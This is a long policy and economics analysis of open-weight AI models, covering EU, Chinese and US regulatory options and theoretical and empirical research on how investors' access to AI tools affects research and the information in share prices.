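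The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which in the Act means that a model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The developer of such a model has to test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, although protection from theft does little once anyone can download the weights.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. A common estimate of this number is

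C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses to process each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, used 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used only 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold.

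Yet V3 was the basis for R1, which matched one of OpenAI's leading models on several benchmarks. Computing power is easy to measure, but it can understate what an efficiently trained model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so it could correct such cases one at a time.

A company that fine-tunes an open model can take on a developer's duties, but the Commission's guidelines suggest this happens only when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A fund that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 50 million tokens of its own research notes would use about three millionths of the original computing power.

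The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could respond by taking its weights off Hugging Face, but copies already downloaded would remain.

### China

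Chinese policy used to favour open release more clearly. In March, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, described China as going "all in" on open source. But in July, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for New American Security (CNAS, 2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussion to growing concern about what the models could do in cyberattacks.

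In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) by August saw the Chinese government moving towards a system in which developers could freely publish basic models, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", China's legal category for data most important to national security and the economy. It would restrict the export of models of any size trained on less sensitive "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). It would also ban the export of technology for generating malicious code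 and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws (EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026)).

Chinese analysts told the state newspaper Global Times that restricted technology can still leave the country if the exporter follows the rules (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). The controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public or access through apps and APIs (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The proposal therefore wouldn't affect a fund that uses Kimi through Moonshot's API, but it could affect a fund that is waiting to download the next version.

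The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered recent models and some it had not yet released (Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026)).

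In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Thorbecke's milder view, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), is that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. The quick registrations and Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November fit Thorbecke's reading better.

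The draft's effect on open releases depends largely on how the ministries would license them. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, describes the licensing as simplified, while *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls it automatic. An automatic licence would be a formality, but officials might still be able to refuse a simplified one. The next version of GLM-5.3 would be a good test, because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, one of the abilities the draft would restrict.

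### Two test cases

The table shows what the US government could do in different situations. One is a model that is already on computers around the world, as GLM-5.3 is. Another is a new foreign model, as GLM-5.2 was when Z.ai published it from China on 13 June 2026, the day after the US government restricted Anthropic's models.

| Tool | Weights already copied worldwide | A new model released abroad |
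|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No effect | No effect unless the other country also requires approval |
| Capability or computing threshold | Can't remove copies | Can impose duties, if the developer complies |
| Liability | Can make a developer or host pay for later harm | Works if the developer has assets within reach |
| Export controls | Almost no effect on the copies | Can limit the chips available for the next model |
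| Procurement ban | Keeps the model out of government work | Same |
| Public funding | Offers users an alternative | Same |
| Safe harbour tied to open releases | Offers users an alternative | Same |

### Approval, thresholds and liability

Requiring approval before release suits open weights because the developer still has the only copies at that point. But the requirement covers developers in only one country. If the United States refused to approve an American model and a Chinese developer published a similar one a month later, attackers would lose very little, and American companies would have one more reason to build on Chinese models. A refusal would accomplish more if the model were well ahead of every open alternative.

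The regulator also needs a rule for deciding which models to examine. A capability threshold, such as whether a model can break into a defended network, addresses the danger more directly than a computing threshold. But it must account for what the model could do after someone alters it, and researchers have no settled way to test that.

Liability rules let developers decide whether to publish a model, but they have to weigh the benefits against the possible cost of harm. These rules are hard to apply when other people can change the product. If someone removes a model's safeguards and uses it to rob a bank, a court has to decide how much of the loss is the original developer's fault. The SAFE AI Act's liability for "unintended actions" might not cover this, since the robber intended the attack.

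Strict liability could also discourage open release altogether, because an open developer can't ban dangerous users or correct every copy. It might have almost no effect on foreign developers. A South Korean bank that sued DeepSeek over hackers' use of its model would have to prove its case and collect damages from a company in China.

A government could regulate hosting companies instead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A host can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, even when the model's developer is in another country. This would help only against attackers who use commercial hosts, since others can run models on their own chips.

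### Where export controls can work

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic required an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. A Lawfare analysis calls this the first time the country had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. Khawam asks what the legal basis is for treating access to a hosted model as an export.

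The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the models. American export rules generally don't apply to software and technology already published for everyone. An article in Just Security argues that requiring a developer to check the nationality of each person who downloads its weights would destroy "the core of open access". The article recommends judging models one by one.

The US order stopped foreigners from using models on Anthropic's servers, while the Chinese draft covers only the transfer of the models themselves. China's approach makes more sense if the aim is to keep control of the technology, since a developer can later cut off an API customer, but the American order is a better fit if officials fear what a foreign user might do with a model immediately.

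Some critics think the order helped China. R Street's *Model Panic* says that the 18-day shutdown boosted Chinese open-weight developers and showed that Washington had a "kill switch". Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would become somewhat more likely to prefer Chinese open models. Z.ai did market GLM-5.2 by promising that any business could download it and run it anywhere, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later.

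The dates alone are weak evidence. Both models must have been in preparation well before 12 June, so the order can't be why they exist, although it may have led some customers to choose them. A better test would be whether foreign companies moved away from American models during the shutdown and stayed away afterwards.

Khawam thinks controls can still work at "chokepoints", and chips are an obvious candidate because developers need them to train the next model and hosts need them to run it. AsiaOne reports that US chip controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

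Chip controls may also encourage open release. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power. A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its weights and let foreign hosts supply the chips. Tighter controls could therefore weaken Chinese models while giving their developers more reason to publish them.

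### What would a ban involve?

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whether the government forbids developers to publish weights, companies to host or sell products built on certain models, or everyone to download or keep a copy.

A ban on publishing weights would be the easiest rule to enforce against American developers, since few companies can train a frontier model, but it could face a constitutional challenge. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that licensing requirements for exporting encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the judges settled the question. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same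 protection, but people don't write or read weights as they do source code.

A ban on commercial use would be the most practical way to keep out a Chinese model. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block the acquisition or use of technology from foreign adversaries if it poses an undue risk to national security. In 2024 the department used this power to stop Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating the copies people already had. Users could legally keep the software, but it became less useful as new threats appeared. Model weights keep working without updates, so a similar order would give people less reason to stop using them.

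Regulators would also have to identify the banned models. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026, and regulators would have to decide how much someone must change a model before it counts as a new one. A disclosure rule like the House chairmen's "AI bill of materials" would have to come before a ban, since customers can't always tell which model a product contains.

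A ban on keeping a copy of a model's weights would be nearly impossible to enforce. Anyone can store the weights on a disk and run the smaller models offline. Police might find some copies during other investigations, but they would have to search private computers to find the rest.

Large companies and regulated investment funds would probably obey a ban on commercial use, because auditors and supervisors could ask which models they run, but criminal groups would not. Such a ban could therefore reduce American reliance on Chinese models while doing very little to prevent misuse, and companies in other countries could keep using those models.

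### Government buying and public money

A procurement ban avoids most of these problems because the government only has to control its own purchases. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. These bans addressed the main way DeepSeek could receive official data, but not models built into other companies' products. The House chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work would go further. A supplier with both government and private customers might drop the models everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

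Another article in Lawfare compares China's open-weight models with the subsidised telecom equipment China once supplied abroad, and warns against "trading access today for dependency tomorrow". Ethiopia, for instance, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain a stronger position in a network it depended on. The comparison supports acting before users become dependent, but it probably overstates how hard it is to switch models. A telecom operator has to replace physical equipment, while DoorDash expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

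Public funding for open models would give companies another option. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to help Ai2, the non-profit that develops OLMo, build fully open models for science. Grants of that size can support useful research models but are unlikely to produce one that competes with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Trading antitrust protection for open weights

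Antitrust law limits how far competitors can cooperate, so the leading American labs, which build the best closed models, have asked Congress for a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, to work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that any lab using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

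The schedule is meant to make American open releases predictable enough to plan products around. According to the proposal, developers choose Chinese models largely because American open releases are voluntary and irregular. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to offer the same American model, which would push its price towards the cost of computing.

The labs might refuse to publish weights in return for the protection. They withhold the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, and competitors could learn more from published weights than from an API. How much the labs would be willing to publish would depend on how much they wanted the protection.

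The delay before each release would be just as hard to settle. The best open models trail closed ones by three to five months on general tests, so an American lab that waited a year would publish a model worse than those already available for free. If it waited only three months, it would lose more API revenue, and defenders would have less time to prepare for attacks that use the model.

Congress would also have to define the permitted cooperation narrowly. Competition among closed developers may have caused much of the fall in AI prices. If a safe harbour for security work also let the labs discuss prices or release dates, buyers could lose more than they gained from the open models.

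## In theory, how does access to AI change what investors choose to find out?

Cheaper AI tools should lead more investors to do research, and prices should then reveal more of what they learn. But as AI gets better at reading public records, discovering a new fact adds less to what investors can learn from those records, so fewer may look for one. Economists have modelled both effects. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether AI makes it cheaper to analyse known facts or to find new ones. None of the models compares open with closed release, so applying them to open weights takes some guesswork.

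### When is information worth paying for?

If share prices reflected all available information, nobody could earn back the cost of research. But if nobody did research, prices would reflect nothing, and the first investor to study a company could profit easily. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed that a market can settle at a point where some investors do research and prices reflect part of what they learn, as long as something besides information also moves prices.

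In their model, a share pays θ + ε. Research can uncover θ, which economists call the fundamental, but nobody can predict ε. Each investor either pays c to learn θ or tries to infer it from the price for free. The price is an imperfect guide because the supply of shares also varies at random. An uninformed investor can't tell whether a high price means that other investors have good news or that fewer shares are for sale.

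This noise keeps research profitable. Without it, uninformed investors could work out θ exactly from the price, so nobody would pay to learn θ. But if nobody paid, the price would contain no information and research would be worthwhile again, so the market would have no equilibrium.

Grossman and Stiglitz assume that the random quantities follow normal distributions and that investors' dislike of risk doesn't depend on their wealth. Information is then worth

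(1/2a) × ln(V₀ / V₁),

where a measures how much investors dislike risk, V₀ is the variance of the payoff for someone who sees only the price, and V₁ is the variance for someone who also knows θ. As more investors learn θ and trade on it, the price follows θ more closely. V₀ falls, and so does the value of the information. Investors therefore keep buying it until its value has fallen to c.

To see how sensitive this can be, set a and all the variances to 1. If a share L of investors are informed, seeing the price is as good as seeing θ with an added error of variance 1/L². An uninformed investor is then left with a variance of 1/(1 + L²) about θ, plus 1 for ε. An informed investor faces only the 1. Setting the value of the information equal to its cost gives

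1 + 1/(1 + L²) = exp(2c).

The price reveals L²/(1 + L²) of the fundamental's variance, which equals 2 − exp(2c).

Now suppose that learning the fundamental costs 0.30 with a closed AI tool and 0.22 with an open one. These costs are made up for illustration.

| Cost of learning the fundamental | Investors who pay | Variance revealed by the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or more | None | 0% |
| 0.30 (closed tool) | 47% | 18% |
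| 0.22 (open tool) | 90% | 45% |
| 0.20 or less | All | 50% |

Cutting the cost by about a quarter nearly doubles the share of investors who are informed and makes the price reveal two and a half times as much information. Further cuts add little, and even a free tool would raise the share of information revealed only from 45% to 50%, because random supply still obscures the rest.

A real switch to an open model would probably have a much smaller effect. Model fees are only part of the cost of research, which also includes data and the analyst's time. Open models on OpenRouter were 87% cheaper in 2025. At that discount, the total would fall from 0.30 to 0.22 only if model fees made up about 31% of the original cost. A small fund that reads a few hundred annual reports a month surely spends a far smaller share of its research budget on them. If open models were only 15% cheaper, as Tunguz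 found for frontier models in July 2026, the total could not fall below 0.255 even if the fee were the only cost. The price would then reveal at most 33% of the variance.

The basic prediction also holds in a different kind of market. Grossman and Stiglitz assume that each investor is too small to move the price and learns either all of θ or none of it. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (Viswanathan and Xing, 2026) studies one large trader who can choose how much to learn, and who knows that other people will infer something from large orders. The cheaper information is, the more precise the signal this trader buys.

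### Why better AI can discourage private research

In the example above, AI made it cheaper to learn the fundamental. Suppose instead that AI gets better at reading public records, and an analyst is deciding whether to visit one of the retailer's suppliers to ask about orders. The visit would give the analyst a private clue, equal to θ plus an error with variance 1. The clue's value depends on what the analyst already knows.

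The same formula gives the clue's value if we ignore what the analyst could learn from the price. Without the AI, the variance of θ is 1 and the variance of the payoff is 2. The clue cuts these to 0.5 and 1.5, so it is worth ½ ln(2/1.5), or about 0.144.

With the AI, public records alone reduce the variance of θ to 0.5, which leaves a payoff variance of 1.5. The clue then reduces the variance of θ to 0.333 and is worth only ½ ln(1.5/1.333), or 0.059. Its value has fallen by 59%, although it is as accurate as before. If the visit costs 0.10, the analyst would make it only without the AI.

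This effect can undo the gain from cheaper research. In the earlier example, an open tool lets investors learn the fundamental for 0.22. If everyone also gets a free AI analysis of public records that resolves half of the fundamental's variance, learning the rest is worth at most ½ ln(1.5), or 0.203, even to an investor who would be the only one to know it. Nobody pays 0.22 for that, so the asset's price reveals nothing beyond the public analysis.

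Before the free analysis, 90% of investors knew the fundamental, and the rest could infer 45% of its variance from the price. Afterwards, everyone knows 50% of the variance. Investors who never did any research are slightly better informed, but nobody discovers the other half.

### New information and shared analysis

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, which Hajime Shimao of Penn State published in November 2026, examines what happens to prices when some investors get better AI. In the model, all investors have the same public records and each also receives a private clue, but some have AI that can extract more from the records.

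A better forecast from public records affects trading in two ways. In the supplier example, the AI reduces the clue's weight in the investor's forecast from one half to one third, which makes trades less sensitive to the clue. But it also reduces the payoff variance that remains after using the clue from 1.5 to 1.33, and with less risk the investor can take a larger position. Dividing the weight by the remaining variance gives the overall response. For each extra unit of good news in the clue, the investor buys a third of a share without the AI and a quarter with it.

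Shimao proves that the first effect always outweighs the second if three conditions hold. The clue must be about the fundamental that drives the payoff, the AI must give the clue the same weight whatever the public news is, and part of the payoff must be unpredictable. The last condition is needed because the two effects would cancel exactly if θ were the only source of risk. The proof covers only the first trades after an upgrade, before investors retrain their AI on the new prices.

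The theorem requires constant weights, which is a serious restriction. Shimao constructs a counterexample in which a better AI distinguishes ordinary public news from unusual news and weights the clue differently in each case. Its forecasts improve, yet on average prices reveal the private clues more precisely. A large language model may well vary the weight it gives a clue in this way, so the theorem doesn't establish what would happen in a market full of such models.

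When investors put less weight on their clues, less private information gets into the price. But the price also starts to reflect the advanced AI's analysis of public records, and investors with a basic AI can learn that analysis from the price. Shimao therefore splits what these investors learn from the price into two parts. New information is what an investor with an advanced AI would also learn from the price. Shared analysis is how much the advanced AI's advantage shrinks once both kinds of investor have seen the price.

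In Shimao's main simulated market, 55% of investors upgrade their AI. Their old AI used only the current economic releases, while the new one also uses releases, prices and dividends from three earlier periods. The table shows the market before the upgrade and after everyone has retrained, with information measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.

| What the price tells an investor with a basic AI | Before | After | Change |
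|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 0.18 | 0.15 | −13% |
| Shared analysis | 0.18 | 0.33 | +84% |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.48 | +36% |

Shared analysis doesn't have to be positive. Suppose public records explain a price movement unrelated to the fundamental. An investor with an advanced AI can subtract that movement and learn more about the fundamental from the rest of the price, while an investor with a basic AI can't. The advanced AI is then more useful to someone who has seen the price than to someone who hasn't.

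Prices revealed the private clues less precisely after the upgrade. Precision fell from 2.47 to 2.26 immediately and to 2.07 after retraining, a total decline of 16%. The investors who had not upgraded caused the second drop. Prices now contained some of the upgraders' analysis, so when the other investors retrained their models, the models relied less on those investors' own clues. An investor's use of private information can therefore change even if that investor never adopts a new AI.

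Shimao also calculates how much an investor gains by upgrading. In this market, the gain fell by 56% as other investors upgraded, because the price already reflected part of what the better AI would have found. In a separate market, investors traded using neural networks, and the upgrade replaced a small network with one about 20 times as large. The gain there fell by 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 in the model's units. If the larger network cost 0.015, an investor would have bought it before the others upgraded but not afterward. Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning about facts is applied here to computing power.

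### How strong is the evidence for these effects?

Shimao repeated the calculations in 180 variants of the main market. All three effects (less new information, more information for investors with a basic AI, and a smaller benefit from upgrading) appeared in each of the 147 variants that settled into a stable outcome. The other 33 did not settle, so the results provide little evidence about less stable markets. The neural-network results come from only three training runs, and those networks were still changing when Shimao measured them.

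Shimao also ran two tests outside the simulated markets, one of which used 58,807 forecasts of American companies' quarterly earnings. Adding the share price, market value and latest monthly return reduced forecast error by 0.60% in a simple statistical model, but by only 0.14% in a richer one. This fits the idea that investors with better analysis learn less from prices, but it doesn't show that the spread of AI has changed what prices contain.

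In the other test, Shimao gave GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol the same anonymous financial data for 50 company quarters, along with a made-up private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecasts responded about 6% less to the private estimate. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. The test can't separate the effect of greater ability from other changes OpenAI made between the two models, and it includes no open model.

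The largest gap is that Shimao's model doesn't include the decision to do research. Its investors get their private clues free, and Shimao sets the share who upgrade to a better AI. The results show how investors use information they already have and how much they would gain from upgrading, but not whether anyone would still pay to visit a supplier. The supplier example suggests that fewer would, but it leaves out the market price, which would partly reveal what other visitors had learned.

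### What a chatbot can learn from its users

An investor who sends a question to an AI model run by another company can reveal to that company what they suspect. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (Kuhle, 2024) models a market in which one dominant chatbot collects such questions from all investors.

Each investor has a private clue about the value of a share and asks a chatbot a question that depends on that clue. The chatbot has the rule that links clues to questions, so it can recover the clues and average them. The errors in the clues cancel out, so the average gives the true value. The market price combines the same clues, but random variation in the supply of shares obscures the result. That variation doesn't affect the chatbot's average, which is calculated directly from the questions.

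The chatbot can infer a share's value even from vague questions. Suppose investors' clues are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. Investors whose clue is below 100 ask why the company is struggling, and the rest ask how fast it will grow. If 31% ask the first question, the chatbot can infer that the share is worth about 105, because about 31% of clues would then fall below 100.

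In Kuhle's model, the chatbot publishes what it has learned, and each investor interprets the answer slightly differently. Investors trade on their interpretations, which makes the price more informative. If the answer contains an error that reaches every investor, part of that error also gets into the price. The table shows the results of Kuhle's formulas when risk aversion and all the variances are 1. The precision of a price is 1 divided by the variance of its error.

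| Market | Precision of the price | Variance left for each investor |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot with a shared error | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Chatbot with no shared error | 4.0 | 0.17 |

In this example, a chatbot with a shared error still improves the price, although about a quarter of the error ends up in it. The error gets into the price because investors interpret the chatbot's answer differently and so can't tell how much of a price movement comes from the mistake. If they all interpreted the answer exactly the same way, they could allow for its effect on the price.

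Investors get their clues free in Kuhle's model, so Kuhle doesn't ask whether they would keep collecting them. The value formula suggests that many might stop. Without a chatbot, one investor's clue is worth ½ ln 2, or 0.35. With an error-free chatbot, it is worth only ½ ln(6/5), or 0.09, assuming everyone else still collects clues and asks questions. If a clue cost 0.10, each investor would rather read the chatbot's answer. But the chatbot can give that answer only because investors shared their clues with it. This is the puzzle Grossman and Stiglitz described, with a chatbot in place of the market price.

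Kuhle also assumes that no single investor is large enough to matter and that the operator publishes everything it learns. A large fund's question could reveal a lot by itself, so the fund might prefer not to ask. An operator could keep what it learned private, or a contract might forbid it from analysing customers' questions. In those cases other investors would gain little or nothing from the pooled questions.

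### What could open weights change?

The theory suggests four ways open weights could affect what investors find out. The last column of the table marks the steps that the theoretical models don't support by themselves.

| Channel | What the models show | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheaper information attracts more buyers | Open weights make research as a whole much cheaper |
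| Customisation | A more accurate clue is worth more | Investors who adapt a model get more accurate clues |
| Shared errors | An error in an answer everyone reads can enter the price | Users of open models share fewer errors |
| Secrecy of queries | An operator can learn from pooled questions | Investors would ask more if no operator could see them |

The effect depends on which task AI makes easier. If an open model helps a fund find lease costs in annual reports, more funds will look for them and prices will reflect them better. But this also makes a supplier visit less valuable. If the model instead helps the fund discover facts that nobody has published, for example by sorting through thousands of its own interviews with shoppers, it could encourage private research. Reading public documents is an obvious use for a language model, so AI may well discourage private research overall.

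A small fund can also end up paying more with open weights if it runs a large model in-house for privacy. Funds are most likely to save money when they use a hosted open model for a lot of routine reading.

Cheaper access to AI may also change the kind of information investors seek. *Open Data and Financial Market Quality* (2026) models markets for data and finds that competition among vendors gives investors wider access to information about companies' fundamentals, which makes prices more accurate. But competition also encourages vendors to sell information about other people's orders, which makes it riskier to offer to trade with all comers. Investors could likewise use cheap AI models to predict other traders' orders instead of companies' profits. The comparison is loose because datasets and AI models do different jobs.

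Customisation could reverse most of the fall in the value of private research. In the supplier example, the AI's analysis of public records reduced the value of the clue from 0.144 to 0.059. Suppose the fund also fine-tunes an open model on notes from its past visits, and that this halves the typical error in its clues. The variance of the error then falls from 1 to 0.25, and the value of the clue rises to 0.126. This calculation shows that such an improvement would be valuable, but not that fine-tuning would achieve it. A fund with few past visits may have too little material to train on, and some closed developers also offer fine-tuning.

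The benefit of free access may also depend on what a fund already has. *The Boundary of Open Data* (Qiu and Wang, 2025) models how much data a society should make open. In the model, better private data and data skills partly replace open data as a source of information, but open data also supports innovation. As private data and skills improve, the optimal amount of open data rises if uncertainty is low and falls if it is high. If AI models work similarly, a fund with excellent private data might gain little information from a free model but still use it to build better research tools.

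Open weights could make shared errors more or less common. Funds that fine-tune the same model on different notes may make different mistakes. But if most funds make only slight changes to one popular open model, they may all repeat its mistakes. Experiments that measure how similarly investors trade when they use the same model can help settle this.

If different users' errors were independent, they might harm prices less than expected. Trades based on mistakes would act much like random supply in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, where more noise makes research more profitable. When research costs 0.30, doubling the variance of supply raises the share of informed investors from 47% to 66%, and the price still reveals 18% of the fundamental's variance.

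This works only while some uninformed investors are left to start doing research. At a cost of 0.22, doubling the variance leads everyone to buy the information, and the price reveals 33% instead of 45%. It also requires informed investors to identify the fundamental correctly. If they all make the same mistake because they use the same model, their trades put the error into the price.

A fund that runs an open model on its own machines may investigate companies that it would not have mentioned to an outside operator. But if many funds did this, nobody could pool their questions, and the market would lose the gain in accuracy that Kuhle predicts. Prices would become more informative overall only if the funds' extra research more than made up for that loss.

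A fund that uses a hosted open model gives up much of this secrecy, although each host sees only some of the questions if many hosts compete. Kuhle's idealised chatbot could still learn the true value from a small share of investors, because even a small share contains a vast number of them. A real host with a few dozen funds as customers would get a much rougher estimate.

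## What happens when investors gain or lose access to AI tools?

Investors trade less when ChatGPT goes down, and a smaller share of the remaining trades seems to come from better-informed investors. Analysts in Italy made fewer and less accurate forecasts during a ban on ChatGPT. The effects of gaining access are more mixed. Mainland Chinese share prices seemed to reflect more bad news after China approved its first public chatbots. But busy American analysts with a new AI tool became less accurate, and some companies published fewer forecasts. Nearly all of these tools ran on a provider's servers. The studies are good evidence that access to AI matters, but none tests whether open weights would have the same effect.

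### When ChatGPT goes down

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used unplanned losses of access to ChatGPT to test whether investors rely on it. They found eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, and measured how much trading changed.

Trading volume fell, but two articles from the researchers' own university give different figures. In *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, Lee puts the drop at roughly 6% of average volume, while Chong puts it at roughly 10% in *Generative AI and the stock market*. Either drop would be large for a product less than a year old.

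Trading volume didn't start to fall until about 30 minutes into a ChatGPT outage. If software had been turning ChatGPT's answers straight into orders, volume would have fallen at once, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to read and think before they traded. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news and for those owned by funds that trade often.

Volume can fall for reasons other than investors knowing less, so Cheng and colleagues also looked at price impact, which is how far a trade moves the price. A trade usually moves the price more when others suspect that the trader knows something they don't. Price impact and the variance of returns both fell during the outages, as they would if informed investors had traded less.

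They then used how much each company's trading volume fell during outages to estimate how much its investors relied on ChatGPT, and found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. This is their most relevant result for price informativeness, but it depends on the strongest assumptions. Companies whose trading falls most in an outage may have more professional investors, who would have made their prices more informative even without ChatGPT.

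Eight outages is a small sample, and something else could have disturbed trading at the same times. Cheng and colleagues searched the news for other services that failed during the outages and found none. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, shows that such comparisons can still mislead. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and infrastructure providers and compared them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. In one comparison, forced sales of borrowers' collateral ran at a quarter of their usual rate during AI outages. But Wu left the cause unresolved. These sales come in bursts when prices move, and in another comparison they were already low before the outages began.

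Wu's main result is clearer. The number of Ethereum accounts releasing a new trading program fell by a third on the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic. It was down by a third again two days later, perhaps because the outage delayed programs at an earlier stage of development. Programs already running kept trading at their usual rate, so these traders evidently used AI to write their programs but not to run them.

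Studies of outages may understate what AI contributes. A fund that used AI to build its trading models could trade normally through an outage, so a study of trading volume would miss how much the fund had relied on AI. People can also keep what they have learned from a tool. Wu cites research in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months worked just as fast when it went down.

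Investors can also switch to another provider. Cheng told Lee that large institutions use several tools, so fears that one outage could shut down the market are unwarranted. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic designed a study that accounts for switching. According to LeCompte, in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they compare how share prices react to news with and without outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025, and treat failures at several providers separately. If investors switch easily, only those joint failures should matter much. One possible weakness is that a major news event could itself overload several chatbots at once.

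ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages on the same day in September 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* uses ChatGPT outages to study how quickly prices absorb information. It measures this with the variance ratio, which compares how much prices move over long and short periods. The ratio rose during outages, which suggests that prices were adjusting more slowly. The paper also estimates that the efficiency gains from ChatGPT peaked about 10 and a half months after its launch, around October 2023, and attributes the peak to users' mistakes becoming correlated. All eight outages that Cheng and colleagues studied came before that peak, so their results may not describe a market in which most investors use AI. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* used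 21 outages from 2023 and 2024 to look for herding among small investors.

It is less clear which investors lose most in an outage. Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell more among institutions than among retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves). But WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which retail trades began, almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, to follow the sentiment that AI found in company information, and stopped following it during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had followed the same kind of signal for years. Both results can be true if institutions used ChatGPT more heavily but individuals had fewer alternatives.

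### A ban in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law and banned it. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. News about a company would affect both groups, so it shouldn't explain a difference between them.

Software for detecting AI-written text suggested that the Italian analysts used less AI during the ban. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts, especially if their earlier reports had shown signs of AI use or they had a technical background. Their forecasts became less accurate and relied more on industry-wide information.

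The main weakness of this result is that it comes from one ban in one country, so something else may have affected Italian analysts that spring. The stronger effect among likely AI users makes that explanation less plausible. AI-text detectors also make mistakes. Some analysts may have found ways around the ban, which would make the measured effect too small.

Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, probably because investors had learned less beforehand. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell shares (the bid–ask spread) also widened.

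This looks like the opposite of what happened during outages, when spreads narrowed, according to Cheng, Lin and Zhao's 2024 draft of *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*. Dealers widen their spreads when they fear trading with better-informed investors. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that a two-hour outage keeps some of those investors away, while a longer ban reduces the analysis available to everyone and increases the advantage of investors who have other sources.

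An earlier version of the Italian study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. The gap is mostly evidence of what investors thought AI was worth to those companies, and it doesn't measure how well anyone was researching them.

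### China's first public chatbots

Some Chinese companies have both A-shares, which trade in mainland China, and H-shares, which trade in Hong Kong. Both give the owner the same claim on the company's profits, but in 2023 the A-shares cost more than twice as much on average. One possible reason is that censorship keeps bad news, especially from abroad, away from mainland investors.

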